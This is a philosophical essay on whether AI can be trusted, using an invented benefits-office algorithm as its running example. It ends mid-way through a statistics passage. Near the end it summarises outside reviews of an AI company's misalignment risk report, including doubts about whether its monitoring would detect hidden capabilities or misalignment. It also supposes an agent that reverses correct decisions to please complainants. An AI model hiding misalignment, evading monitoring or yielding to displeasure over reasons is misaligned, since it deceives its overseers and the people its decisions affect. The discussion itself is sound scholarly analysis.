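Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches Hatherley's conclusion by considering what trust is for. He takes up three possible replies to the usual argument against trust in AI. Some people do experience trust in AI, and it seems high-handed to tell them that they don't. People also trust animals and institutions, which aren't human either. And it may be unfair to judge a new kind of relationship by the standard of human friendship.

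Al draws on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson on how the concept of trust could have arisen. In their accounts, trust and trustworthiness help people overcome their vulnerability. For trust to do this, the trusted party has to respond to it. Al argues that animals and institutions can respond to trust, but that narrow AI, software for a limited range of tasks, cannot. He concludes that people should place their trust in those who can respond to it and whom they can hold responsible.

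A claimant at the benefits office tells her caseworker that her landlord will evict her on Friday, and he moves her file to the top of the pile because she is counting on him. An algorithm that scores income, rent and household size gives her the same number whether she is desperate or comfortable. The office could add a box for urgent cases, but the result would then depend on what she typed. Al would presumably say that the people who added the box had responded to claimants in advance, and that the software had not. This argument is better than simply assuming that trust needs goodwill, because it gives a reason. But it depends on software being unable to respond to the fact that someone is counting on it, and that could change.

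### Impossible or merely a bad idea

Durán and Pozzi separate the claim that trust in AI is impossible from the claim that it is undesirable. Warning people against trusting AI would be pointless if nobody could do it, but the two claims are consistent if "impossible" means that such trust can never be apt. A person can still trust an AI, just as a child can be angry with a table, and that trust may do harm.

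Critics worry most that companies will shift blame onto their AI systems. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose view Durán and Pozzi report, expects malicious companies to avoid liability by pointing to their software's autonomy. Ryan likewise thinks that calling AI trustworthy elevates it and lets its makers disown it. If a fault in a self-driving car's software caused a crash, he writes, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to say that the car had acted by itself.

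The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces this charge to a long philosophical tradition in which trust requires a human quality that technologies lack. He warns that if people ignore the confusion, they may assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it and so damage the practices of accountability and liability. Because he expects the phrase to survive anyway, he urges scholars to study how trust forms in a democracy and what people's distrust reveals about power.

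Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, doubts that trust causes confusion about responsibility. He thinks a better explanation is the large number of people who design, install and maintain an AI system. This seems plausible for the benefits office. A refusal letter that begins "the system has determined" hides the manager's role whether or not the claimant trusts the system.

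The argument about blame is partly empirical, so analysing the word "trust" can't settle it. It also doesn't depend on the argument from goodwill. Someone could think it appropriate to trust machines and still advise companies not to say so in their advertising. Someone else could think that trusting machines is a mistake, but a harmless one, like thanking a cash machine.

### Defences that make the machine enough of a partner

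Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, starts from the role robots play in people's social lives. According to Ryan, Coeckelbergh holds that a robot may fail the usual criteria for trust and still take part in "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust", because people experience it as something like another person. On this view, people talk to the machine, deal with it and find that they already trust it, without first inspecting its inner life.

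This describes some users well. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced, because it can deceive people about what the machine is and hide its makers' responsibility. Companies can also design a system to appear trustworthy. Nickel cites two specialists, Siau and Wang, who advise that presenting AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people start trusting it. If appearing trustworthy were enough, a firm could make its product more deserving of trust by giving it a friendlier face, without fixing its errors.

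Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2021) reject the second premise in *Intentional machines*. They argue that AI systems carry intentions in a technically mediated form, and that people can judge a system by its reliability, competence and intentions. Durán and Pozzi explain the idea with an example that Starke and colleagues take from the sociologist Bruno Latour, the Berlin key, which nobody can take out of the lock without locking the door. The key has no desires, but its shape makes tenants do what its designer intended. On this view, the key has agency in a minimal sense, and an algorithm can too. People then have a reason to distrust the "intentions" of a discriminatory algorithm, and a reason to trust an algorithm whose workings they can interpret.

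Durán and Pozzi object that minimal agency may be the wrong kind of agency for trust. Trust goes beyond reliance partly because we expect those we trust to answer for their failures, and the Berlin key isn't answerable to a tenant who gets locked out. It is also unclear why the intentions should count as the key's, since a landlord wanted the doors locked and a locksmith made the key. Likewise, a benefits algorithm that refuses too many people could reflect what the benefits office wanted or failed to care about, and a claimant would learn more by asking the office.

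### Defences that change what trust requires

C. Thi Nguyen (2022) describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it is reliable, as a climber relies on her rope. This kind of trust does not depend on goodwill. Nguyen also answers the betrayal test, arguing that people make the things they trust part of how they think and act, so they can feel betrayed when those things fail, as they can by their own memory.

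Zanotti and colleagues place Nguyen's view near accounts that measure trust by how little a person checks. Durán and Pozzi object to those accounts that people often rely on things without checking them, so it is unclear what trust adds. Their objection probably applies to Nguyen's view too. Nguyen's best reply would be that the unquestioning attitude explains behaviour that an estimate of reliability alone does not. But this doesn't show that the attitude is wise, or give the person harmed a claim on anyone. A caseworker who has stopped questioning the algorithm trusts it in Nguyen's sense, but a manager might reasonably want him to start questioning it again.

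Nickel's account concerns discretion, the authority to answer a question that no rule settles in advance. For example, a doctor who used to decide from her own observations whether a frail patient needed a certain intervention now largely follows a software program's colour-coded risk score. For Nickel, she trusts the software if she gives it this authority because she predicts that it will perform well and also thinks it ought to. The "ought" comes from the software's purpose. A system for predicting hospital readmissions ought to predict them decently, as a corkscrew ought to open bottles.

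This lets Nickel keep a moral element in trust without attributing a mind to the machine. When the software takes over some of the doctor's discretion, the people who designed and installed it, not the software itself, have a moral obligation to make sure that it does its job without undercutting values such as fairness and the patient's well-being. They owe this to the doctor because they invited her trust. Nickel agrees with Ryan that people who trust software can wrongly treat it as human, but says that trusting it doesn't require this.

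Durán and Pozzi object that it is unclear whom or what the doctor is trusting. If only the designers bear the obligation, the doctor may be trusting them rather than the system. Nickel leaves that possibility open, but his account does explain why a company that advertises its software as dependable for a task takes on more responsibility than one that merely sells it. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an expert panel settled on much the same minimal definition of trust: giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task.

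Nickel adds four questions for checking whether such trust is sound, and they transfer easily to the invented office:

- **Over what question does the algorithm get discretion?** It decides whether a claimant qualifies, and should not also decide whether she is dishonest.
- **Are there good reasons for giving it?** It is cheaper and makes fewer errors in total, but it wrongly refuses more people.
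- **Does the person giving it know those reasons?** The manager may, while a caseworker who only sees a score may not.
- **Does the discretion have proper limits?** It would not if the office quietly began to use the scores to rank its caseworkers.

The account covers claimants much less. A claimant doesn't hand over any discretion, since she never had the authority to decide her own claim. So even one of the more careful defences of trust in AI excludes her from the trust relationship, although Nickel thinks designers owe care to patients as well as to doctors.

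### Functions and obligations

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, go further and argue that a machine has obligations of its own, which come from its functions. On their account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A machine has a design function, which comes from what its designer intended. It may also have an etiological function, which comes from the history that explains why things of its kind still exist. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts did so, which benefited the animals that had them and helps explain why hearts still exist.

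The second kind of function accounts for bad design. A cancer detector whose design made it miss the simplest tumours would do exactly what its designer planned, yet it would plainly be less trustworthy than a normal detector. Simion and Kelp explain this by saying that cancer detectors continue to exist because they find tumours, and that this history takes precedence over the design when the two conflict. They also use function to decide which demands apply to which machine. A credit-scoring system should explain its decisions because people need to know why they didn't get a mortgage, but a complex diagnostic system need not explain its results to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

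One objection is that the account covers too much. A knife has a function and a strong disposition to cut, but few people would say that a sharp knife fulfils its obligations. If it does, "trustworthy" means almost the same as "works as it should", and critics already accept that machines can work as they should.

The benefits office example raises a worse difficulty. Suppose that these algorithms spread because they save offices money, and that some of the saving comes from wrongful refusals, as in the invented ledger. If this benefit to offices helps explain why the software survives, then withholding money looks like part of its function, and a system that wrongly refused more people might count as more trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could answer that only the benefit to claimants matters, or that the software survives because it decides correctly. But then they need another principle to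 choose whose benefit counts, and much of the moral judgment would depend on that principle.

### A separate kind of trust for machines

Zanotti and colleagues ask why anyone wants the phrase "trustworthy AI". They look at the Commission's ethics guidelines, where accuracy and technical robustness fall under just one of seven requirements. The others include privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight. A skin-cancer detector can do very well in tests but much worse on dark skin because its training images included too few examples of it. They argue that a notion limited to test performance would miss this problem, and that "trustworthy" is a convenient word for what such a notion leaves out.

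One proposal is to use two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both apply when someone is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome, and both require more than reliability. Between people, the additional requirement may be a moral obligation. If Jessie holds a rickety ladder for a colleague, she could get distracted, but her duty not to let him fall on purpose reassures him. For AI, the additional requirements are features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy.

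The proposal avoids the category mistake by dropping the claim that machines have motives, but it may also lose what distinguishes trust from reliance. Jessie's duty reassures her colleague because Jessie can recognise it and act on it when nobody is watching. An algorithm's fairness is a measurable property, such as equal error rates for different groups. A critic can argue that the office needs an algorithm that is reliable and reliably fair, and that calling this trust adds nothing. Zanotti and colleagues argue more convincingly that accuracy alone isn't a good enough reason to hand decisions over.

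### Agents that promise and apologise

Ryan and Al limited their arguments to narrow AI. A language-model agent does not fit that description well, because the same agent can read payslips, draft a letter and answer a complaint about the letter. Suppose the software company gives the office such an agent, and the agent writes to a claimant that it will review her case by Friday. When she replies that it has ignored her rent increase, it apologises, rereads the file and changes the result.

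This case is the hardest for Al's argument. The agent changes its conduct when a claimant tells it that she is counting on it, so it is at least outwardly responsive. If trust exists to help people overcome their vulnerability, that might be enough, since the claimant gets her money whether or not the responsiveness goes deeper. A defender of Al could reply that he also wants trust to go to those whom people can hold responsible. The agent loses nothing if it breaks its promise, and unless the software stores the complaint, it may repeat the error with the next claimant.

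An agent's apology is only weak evidence that it has more than outward responsiveness. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often apologise when they hear a complaint, so an agent could produce the words whether or not anything mattered to it. Ryan describes machines' emotional reactions as "pre-defined", which is wrong for these systems because nobody wrote their replies in advance. But his deeper claim, that a machine does not care about the outcome, could still be true.

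The agent's response to an unfair complaint would be a better test than its apology. If it apologises just as warmly to a claimant it rightly refused, and reverses that decision too, it is responding to displeasure rather than to reasons. This matters because a trustworthy person sometimes has to let somebody down, as the example of the friend with the kidnapped politician shows. An agent that held firm when a complaint was mistaken and gave way when it was justified would come closer to what the normative account demands, but it would still need to be something we could appropriately blame. Durán and Pozzi (2025) ask whether systems with minimal agency are as responsible and accountable as people, a question that fluent conversation does not settle.

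Hawley holds that trust requires a commitment. The agent's message is worded as one, but it is more natural to say that the office has committed itself, as it would have if a clerk had sent the letter. The claimant can then reproach someone who is able to put things right. Treating the promise as the agent's own would give the office an excuse, which is what Bryson feared.

Nickel's account applies most easily to such agents. People who assert something commit themselves to its being true or justified, and he thinks similar norms explain what users expect of artificial speech. Users can call a system deceptive without believing it has a mind. An agent that tells a claimant "your file is complete" therefore creates a more definite expectation than a score alone, and its developers and deployer have more to live up to. Such an agent also makes misplaced trust more likely. Under the Commission's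 guidelines, AI systems should not present themselves as human, but an agent can identify itself as software in its first line and still sound like a considerate caseworker after that.

### What depends on the answer

The difference matters to the manager mainly in cases that nobody foresaw. When a claimant's papers burn in a house fire, a decent caseworker will look for another way to establish her income, even though no instruction mentions fires. His goodwill makes up for gaps in the rules. If the algorithm has no goodwill, the manager has to deal with those gaps herself by deciding in advance which claims must go to a person. The algorithm might handle some unusual cases well, but she would need evidence of that beyond its success with ordinary claims.

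She can do this without settling the philosophical dispute. Ryan and Nickel would both want her to know what the algorithm is for, how well it does that and who answers for it. Zanotti and colleagues would add that she should look for groups of claimants it treats worse, and Ryan could accept that without calling the result trust.

Whether the system can be trusted affects where a claimant should direct her expectations. If software can only be relied on, it is pointless for her to appeal to its good intentions or to resent it, though she may still resent the office that uses it. On Hatherley's view, losing a caseworker she trusted is a real loss even if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes. None of the defences of machine trust gives her much reason to feel that she has gained a different kind of trust in exchange, though a defender might say that she has.

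Part of the dispute is about words. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats it as a conceptual engineering problem of whether to extend the concept of trust to things that are not agents, given the purposes the concept serves. One of those purposes is to distinguish trust from reliance. *The epistemologies of trust* describes several groups that use the word differently. Some mean measurement and others mean a social contract, so an engineer and a philosopher can disagree about "trustworthy AI" without disagreeing about any system. Zanotti and colleagues mention the option of treating the phrase as a metaphor, which would answer the objection that it is nonsense.

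Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". If the office made this change in its leaflet, the figures in the ledger would stay the same, but readers could ask what the algorithm is reliable at. The office would have to answer that it is much better than the caseworkers at not paying people who don't qualify, and slightly worse at paying people who do.

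## Deciding whether to trust the engineers and organisations behind the system

A manager who accepts that she can rely on an algorithm but not trust it may still trust the company that sold it to her. Some philosophers take the reductive view that trusting a thing is only ever trusting the people behind it. Margit Sutrop holds this view about AI, and Gloria Origgi holds it about bridges. For Origgi, someone who trusts a bridge not to crumble really trusts the people who built it and those responsible for its upkeep.

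A practical argument for trusting the engineers and organisations behind a system is that people can respond to trust. Today's narrow AI cannot, according to Al in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. The same goes for blame. Al points out that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not improve the next route, but blaming its developers might.

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, doubts that all trust in technology reduces to trust in the people behind it. When he turns the key of his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees built the car, but they do not fire the ignition, and nobody would normally say that they started it. Nickel argues that we can trust someone to do something only if we could rely on them to do that very thing. He concludes that when he trusts the car to start, he is trusting the car itself.

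He holds that a person who trusts something thinks it is worth relying on and feels entitled to its performance. This entitlement is a sense that the thing is *supposed* to work, which is weaker than a right against another person. For example, it makes sense to be irritated when a vending machine fails to register a coin, because coins are supposed to work in vending machines, but someone who bets on heads has no reason to be angry with the coin when it lands on tails.

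A defender of the reductive view could reply that the driver instead trusts Honda to design and test an ignition that fires. This seems right, since Honda's employees did that work and she relies on it, but it narrows the view. Trust in the makers now covers work they finished years ago, while whether the ignition fires this morning depends on the car. Similarly, a claimant at the invented benefits office could trust the software company to have built its algorithm carefully, but a careful company can still sell an algorithm that gets her claim wrong.

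### How trust reaches an engineer

Unlike patients, who meet their doctors, drivers rarely meet the engineer who designed a bridge. They use the bridge and presume that the engineer took suitable care. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes engineers as "standing behind" what they make. He calls this trust linear but indirect because it runs from the user through the technology to the engineer.

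For a driver to be justified in trusting a bridge because of its engineer, the bridge has to hold as a result of the engineer's work. Otherwise, her care would be no reason to drive across. The engineer must also have accepted some responsibility towards the people who will use the bridge. Finally, the driver needs a reason to believe all this about a stranger, and professions exist partly to supply one. Engineers' codes of ethics commit them to avoid harming the public and to work from up-to-date knowledge, and outsiders can tell from a professional title that the holder has the training.

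The Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended a type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site who saw the structure straining. The public lost confidence in the whole profession. After a second disaster at the same place, Canadian engineers adopted a ritual in which new engineers pledge responsibility towards society and receive a ring. Many still follow it. Most people who write software for benefits offices need no licence and take no pledge, so a claimant has less basis for trusting them than a driver has for trusting the engineers who designed a bridge.

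Nickel does not think that indirect trust in engineers fully explains how people trust automated systems. He compares engineers to the author and director of a play, who stay off stage but take most of the criticism. However, users do not rely on the engineers for the particular performance they need. The same explanation would also apply to buses and bannisters, so it cannot show why automation in particular seems to call for trust. He therefore treats the makers as one of three supports for such trust. The others are the social cues that designers build in and the fact that these systems, unlike bridges, can draw correct or incorrect conclusions.

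He then proposes two conditions, as hypotheses for discussion, under which a user's trust in an automated system is warranted:

- **Hypothetical transparency.** If the user knew and reflected on the reasons that influence the system, she would accept them as relevant and strong from the standpoint of her own interests.
- **Internal adequacy.** She has seen the system do the task adequately, or has other support for expecting it to, such as her colleagues' judgement or a commitment by its makers to take her interests into account.

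If a recruiter thinks that fairness requires affirmative action, hiring software that ignores applicants' sex, age and name fails the first condition for her, however smoothly it works. The makers' commitment counts as evidence under the second condition.

Like Nickel's account of discretion, these conditions concern the user, so an algorithm could meet both for the manager even if its decisions rest on reasons that a claimant would reject. Nickel derives from his conditions a duty for engineers not to deceive people about the grounds for trust, but a company could fulfil that duty towards the office without telling claimants anything.

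### Where the chain weakens

After the Quebec disaster, people distrusted Cooper and other engineers. After Dieselgate (Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal) and the collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, people distrusted Volkswagen, the motorway company Autostrade and the government bodies that should have supervised them, either as well as the engineers or instead of them. Nickel attributes this change partly to the state taking on more responsibility for technological risk, and partly to the spread of auditing, which gave some oversight to companies and accountancy firms.

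So many people contribute to a benefits algorithm that it is hard to know whom to blame or whom to trust. Nickel suspects that people who long for somebody to trust in such conditions may settle on celebrity entrepreneurs like Steve Jobs. That is understandable, but they can infer little from a founder's fame about who tested the software.

Learned behaviour weakens the link between the engineer's work and the result, because nobody writes the rule behind a learned score. A bridge designer, by contrast, can explain why each beam is there. If the caseworkers used to refuse many claims with handwritten payslips because they found them hard to read, an algorithm trained on those decisions might count handwriting against a claimant, although no engineer chose that rule or would defend it. The company can still vouch for its choice of training data, its tests and its search for patterns of this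 kind. This is a real commitment to a procedure, but it gives the claimant less than an engineer's assurance that each part will do its job.

The software company also never meets the claimant. Bridge engineers rarely meet drivers either, but that matters less because everyone involved wants the bridge to stay up. The software company's customer is the office, which may disagree with a claimant about what counts as a good result. If the contract asks for 96 percent of decisions to be right, the algorithm in the example meets the target exactly and still wrongly refuses 350 people. A claimant who trusts the company to keep its word is relying on a promise the company made to the office.

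A deployer can also weaken the grounds for trusting a system by using it in a way its developer didn't intend. Suppose a company designs a score to help caseworkers decide which files to read first, and an office starts refusing every claim above a certain score. The company can fairly say that it never endorsed that use. Anyone who trusts the refusals must then trust the office, which may employ nobody who can test whether the score is suitable for deciding claims.

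For this reason it helps to ask who trusts what, and in what respect, as Kroeger recommends in *What is trust in technology?*. People who say in a survey that they trust self-driving cars may trust them to keep the driver safe, but not to keep their data private. Cyclists, car rental companies and insurers would each want something different from the same car. People who distrust an algorithm may suspect the data its developers used, or they may suspect that an agency wants a "pseudo-objective justification" for a policy it had already chosen. Better data would address only the first suspicion.

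### System trust and the person at the counter

Someone who accepts a banknote assumes that money works and that the next shop will take the note, without asking about the character of the central bankers. In *Trust and Power*, Luhmann called this system trust, because it rests on an impersonal order rather than on any particular person. It grows through long, uneventful use. Outsiders can't check such a system themselves, so they also depend on specialists inside it checking one another. Much of this would count as confidence in Luhmann's later vocabulary.

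A claimant who has never heard of the software company may have system trust in the benefits administration, with its laws, trained staff and auditors. That trust could survive the introduction of an algorithm because it never depended on a particular caseworker, but it might also last after it is no longer justified. If colleagues used to catch each other's mistakes and the office has stopped rechecking refusals, the claimant is relying on a safeguard that no longer exists, and she can't see that it has gone.

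Giddens used the term "access points" for the places where people meet someone from the system. Airline passengers know little about engines or air traffic control, but they see the cabin crew, whose calm manner reassures them. Giddens thought that the passengers' trust is really in the system, which the crew only represent. He also thought a system is vulnerable at its access points, because they remind people that fallible humans run it, and a bad enough encounter can put someone off the whole system.

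A caseworker is an access point in Giddens's sense. He can reassure claimants, and he also carries information back to the office. If the form confuses people who are paid weekly, he hears about it within days. A web form does neither job unless somebody reads the complaints. Giddens's idea mostly concerns reassurance, but carrying information back probably matters more to whether the office deserves trust.

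Cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers, apparently without destroying people's trust in banks. But a customer can check a cash machine by counting the notes, whereas a claimant who gets a refusal letter often can't tell whether the refusal is wrong, so even years of experience may teach her little about how well the system works. On the other hand, claimants whom caseworkers treated rudely may be glad to deal with a form.

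A language-model agent once again gives people something like a person to deal with, and it can be patient with everyone at any hour. A caseworker helps to decide claims, so his attentive manner is some evidence, though weak, of how the office treats them, whereas an agent's manner is mostly evidence of how its developer wanted it to sound. Nickel regards designing such a manner as deceptive manipulation if it makes a system seem more trustworthy without giving people better reasons to trust it or making it easier to use.

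### Whether an organisation can be betrayed of trust or only regulated

Hawley's view that trust involves believing in someone's commitment fits organisations fairly easily. An organisation commits itself through laws, contracts and published promises, which outlast the people who made them. Goodwill is harder to find in an organisation, and Al looks for it in the staff. In his view, a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust is not trustworthy, even if it delivers perfect care.

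Al's requirement may be too strict. Suppose the benefits office reopens a file within three days of any complaint, and the staff follow this rule out of habit rather than concern for claimants. Al would presumably say that claimants can rely on the office but not trust it. Hawley could call it trustworthy as long as it keeps its commitments. Al's requirement matters more when the rule doesn't cover a case. If a complaint arrives in a language that nobody in the office reads, for example, staff who care about the claimant will look for a translator.

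Nickel thinks that people can be appropriately angry with an institution that has failed, even when they know of no individual who is to blame. This suggests that they expected something of the institution and did not merely predict what it would do. If the office had promised that a person would read every refusal, and then quietly ended the practice, many claimants would say that it had betrayed them, even if the manager who made the promise had retired. Such anger does not fit the sceptical view that companies do whatever profit and the law make them do, and that people should therefore regulate them rather than trust them.

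Regulation doesn't remove the need for trust either, since a regulator usually depends on what the company tells it. Organisations can also revise their own commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between the critic Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Calvin complained, among many other things, that the company had abandoned a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards on its models and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

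Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. Costly measures are better evidence of a company's intentions than statements are, because a company that only wanted to look careful could do so more cheaply. But they don't replace a commitment, which other people can plan around even when keeping it has become inconvenient for the company.

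A trustworthy technology company would presumably need competence as well as commitment. Karen Jones has argued that the most helpful kind of trustworthy person also lets others know what they can count on her for and where her competence ends. Before the office signs the contract, the company selling the benefits algorithm could disclose that the algorithm wrongly refuses more people than caseworkers do, what sort of claims it was tested on, and which uses to avoid. Claimants will never read the contract, so anything the company or the office wants them to know has to appear on the form or in the letter.

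### When the organisation gains from the error

Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses software to score each customer's risk of future illness. The insurer raises premiums for people with high scores, or declines to cover them. Independent agencies have certified that the software meets many requirements and regulations, such as those on official lists for "trustworthy AI". A customer may still be right to distrust it. The insurer makes more money if the score overstates her risk, which gives her a reason for distrust even if the insurer overcharges no one. She might also object that she can't see how the scoring works, or that no machine should make such a serious decision.

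The insurer's incentive can't fully explain the customer's distrust, since bakers would also earn more by overcharging and most people buy bread without distrust. But she can compare bread prices more easily than predictions about her own kidneys. The certificate doesn't help much, because it covers the software and she worries about how the insurer uses it. Even if the score is perfectly accurate, the insurer could lower the threshold at which it refuses cover.

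The benefits office has a similar conflict of interest, since it saves money on each wrongful refusal. Even if the manager is scrupulous and nobody involved wishes claimants harm, a stricter setting will look like a saving, and a more generous one like a cost, whenever somebody proposes adjusting the algorithm. The software company wants the office to renew its contract, so it has little reason to object.

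This kind of distrust need not extend to everything, and Paaßen and colleagues draw on psychological research in which people can trust and distrust the same thing at once. A claimant might trust the algorithm to add up her income correctly but suspect the office's choice of eligibility threshold. A better algorithm would not remove that suspicion, but an outside body might if it examined a sample of refusals that neither the office nor the company could choose.

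### Outsiders who check a company's assurances

Outsiders have scrutinised Anthropic's own account of the dangers of its models in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, roughly the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, among other risks. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

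METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

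So the reviewers accepted the company's conclusion but not much of its argument. A low risk that depends on limited capabilities gives people a reason to rely on today's models, but the risk will need to be assessed again when more capable models arrive. It also gives people little reason to trust the company's methods with those models.

The reviewers disclosed the limits of their review. They described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

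METR had much wider access for a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot weigh the redacted evidence themselves, so this kind of outside review moves some of their trust from the company to the reviewer.

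Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR hasn't earned trust as a reviewer of Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, and it says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

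METR's published record counts against the suggestion that it merely does Anthropic a favour. Besides the October review, METR (2026) had judged in May that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The objection about access is harder to answer, because nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive if METR found something that threatened the company's business, and Anthropic would decide whether METR could return.

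## Estimating how often it fails and whether the delegation is worth it

The manager of the benefits office can ask how often the software company's algorithm gets claims wrong without first settling whether the company deserves trust. But she does need a reason to believe the algorithm's outputs. Some philosophers would have her examine how the algorithm turns a claim into a decision, while others would have her examine how people built, tested and maintained it.

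### Looking inside the algorithm

People who favour transparency want to see which inputs and steps led to an output. Modern systems are usually too complicated for anyone to follow directly, so engineers write other software to explain them. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes one such tool, LIME, which fits a much simpler model to the system's behaviour around a single case. If a medical system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can report that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and that the lack of fatigue counted against it.

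Durán and Pozzi give the example of a tool that measures how much each input influenced a result. A system had classed Mr X, a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with 14,000 dollars in capital gains, as having a low income. Only 2.1 percent of people with gains above 10,000 dollars fall into that class, so one might suspect that his origin had affected the result. The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education. A caseworker could use a report like this to discover that a refusal depended on a misread rent figure.

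But the explanation tool is software too. It may be biased or leave something out, and a bank could choose a tool whose reports favour the bank. Checking it would take a second tool, which would need a third, and so on. Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop this regress. One is to keep adding tools until one is simple enough for people to check directly, which is impractical and requires an argument that the justification survives every step. The other is to accept some tool on faith, which leaves the original question unanswered.

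The regress is probably less damaging for the office than this suggests, because a caseworker can check the tool without a second tool. The caseworker can copy a refused claim, change the rent figure and run it again. If the tool's explanation was that the rent alone decided the case, and the decision stays the same, the tool was wrong. But this check tests the algorithm's behaviour, so it already goes beyond looking inside the algorithm.

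Durán and Pozzi's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a system classifies a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and wider than six millimetres. Knowing this doesn't show that the classification is right. One also has to know that these features indicate melanoma, and that knowledge comes from medicine.

### Judging it from the outside

Durán's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody can follow the algorithm's inner workings. A reliable algorithm usually produces true outputs. Durán compares it to a microscope. Scientists believe what they see through one because its makers applied the laws of optics, observers have the right training, and other scientists can accept or reject an observation.

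Durán sorts the signs of reliability, which he calls indicators, into three kinds. One is technical performance, which includes error rates, testing and data handling. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly in this respect because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to catch a failure.

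Scientific practice concerns whether the system is based on sound knowledge of its subject. For the benefits office, that would include whether "household income" means the same in the software as in the law.

The third kind of indicator is social and comes from outsiders who debate, replicate and test the results. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and literature, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then reported more herpes infections in certain patients who took the drug, and the team behind the finding became cautious about recommending it for those patients.

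A system can score very well on technical measures and still give people no reason to believe its results. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a system on more than 1,850 ID photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. Its AUC was 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95 percent accuracy, but AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the system on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that it still could not justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the system had no connection to accepted knowledge about either.

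A company that advertises 96 percent accuracy has to explain what its software predicts correctly 96 percent of the time. A benefits algorithm trained on old decisions, for example, may be predicting what a caseworker would have decided, mistakes included.

Durán and Pozzi raise two difficulties for computational reliabilism. The first is that a cancer system whose diagnoses generally match those of oncologists still counts as reliable after it tells a patient with cancer that she is healthy. It is unclear whether doctors may go on relying on it or must first reconsider how they use it. The second is that nobody is likely to have all the relevant indicators, so the few available can have too much influence. They call this the "tyranny of the few". For example, an office that has only an error rate and a certificate may rely heavily on both.

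The definition also sets a low bar. An algorithm that decided only 60 percent of claims correctly would be right most of the time, even though the caseworkers decide 94 percent correctly. Reliability also depends on which decisions are counted. The office's algorithm is right in 96 percent of all its decisions but in only 82.5 percent of its refusals, since 350 of its 2,000 refusals are wrong. The manager thinks about all 10,000 claims, but a claimant who has been refused should consider the refusals, and so has less reason than the manager to trust the algorithm.

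### What a test sample proves

The error rates in the invented example are given, but a real manager would have to estimate them. Suppose that experienced caseworkers recheck 200 of the algorithm's decisions, drawn at random, and find 8 wrong. That is 4 percent, which looks better than the caseworkers' 6 percent, but another random sample of 200 might have contained 5 errors or 12.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an interval. The 95% Wilson interval for this sample contains every true error rate *r* for which

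|0.04 − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/200)

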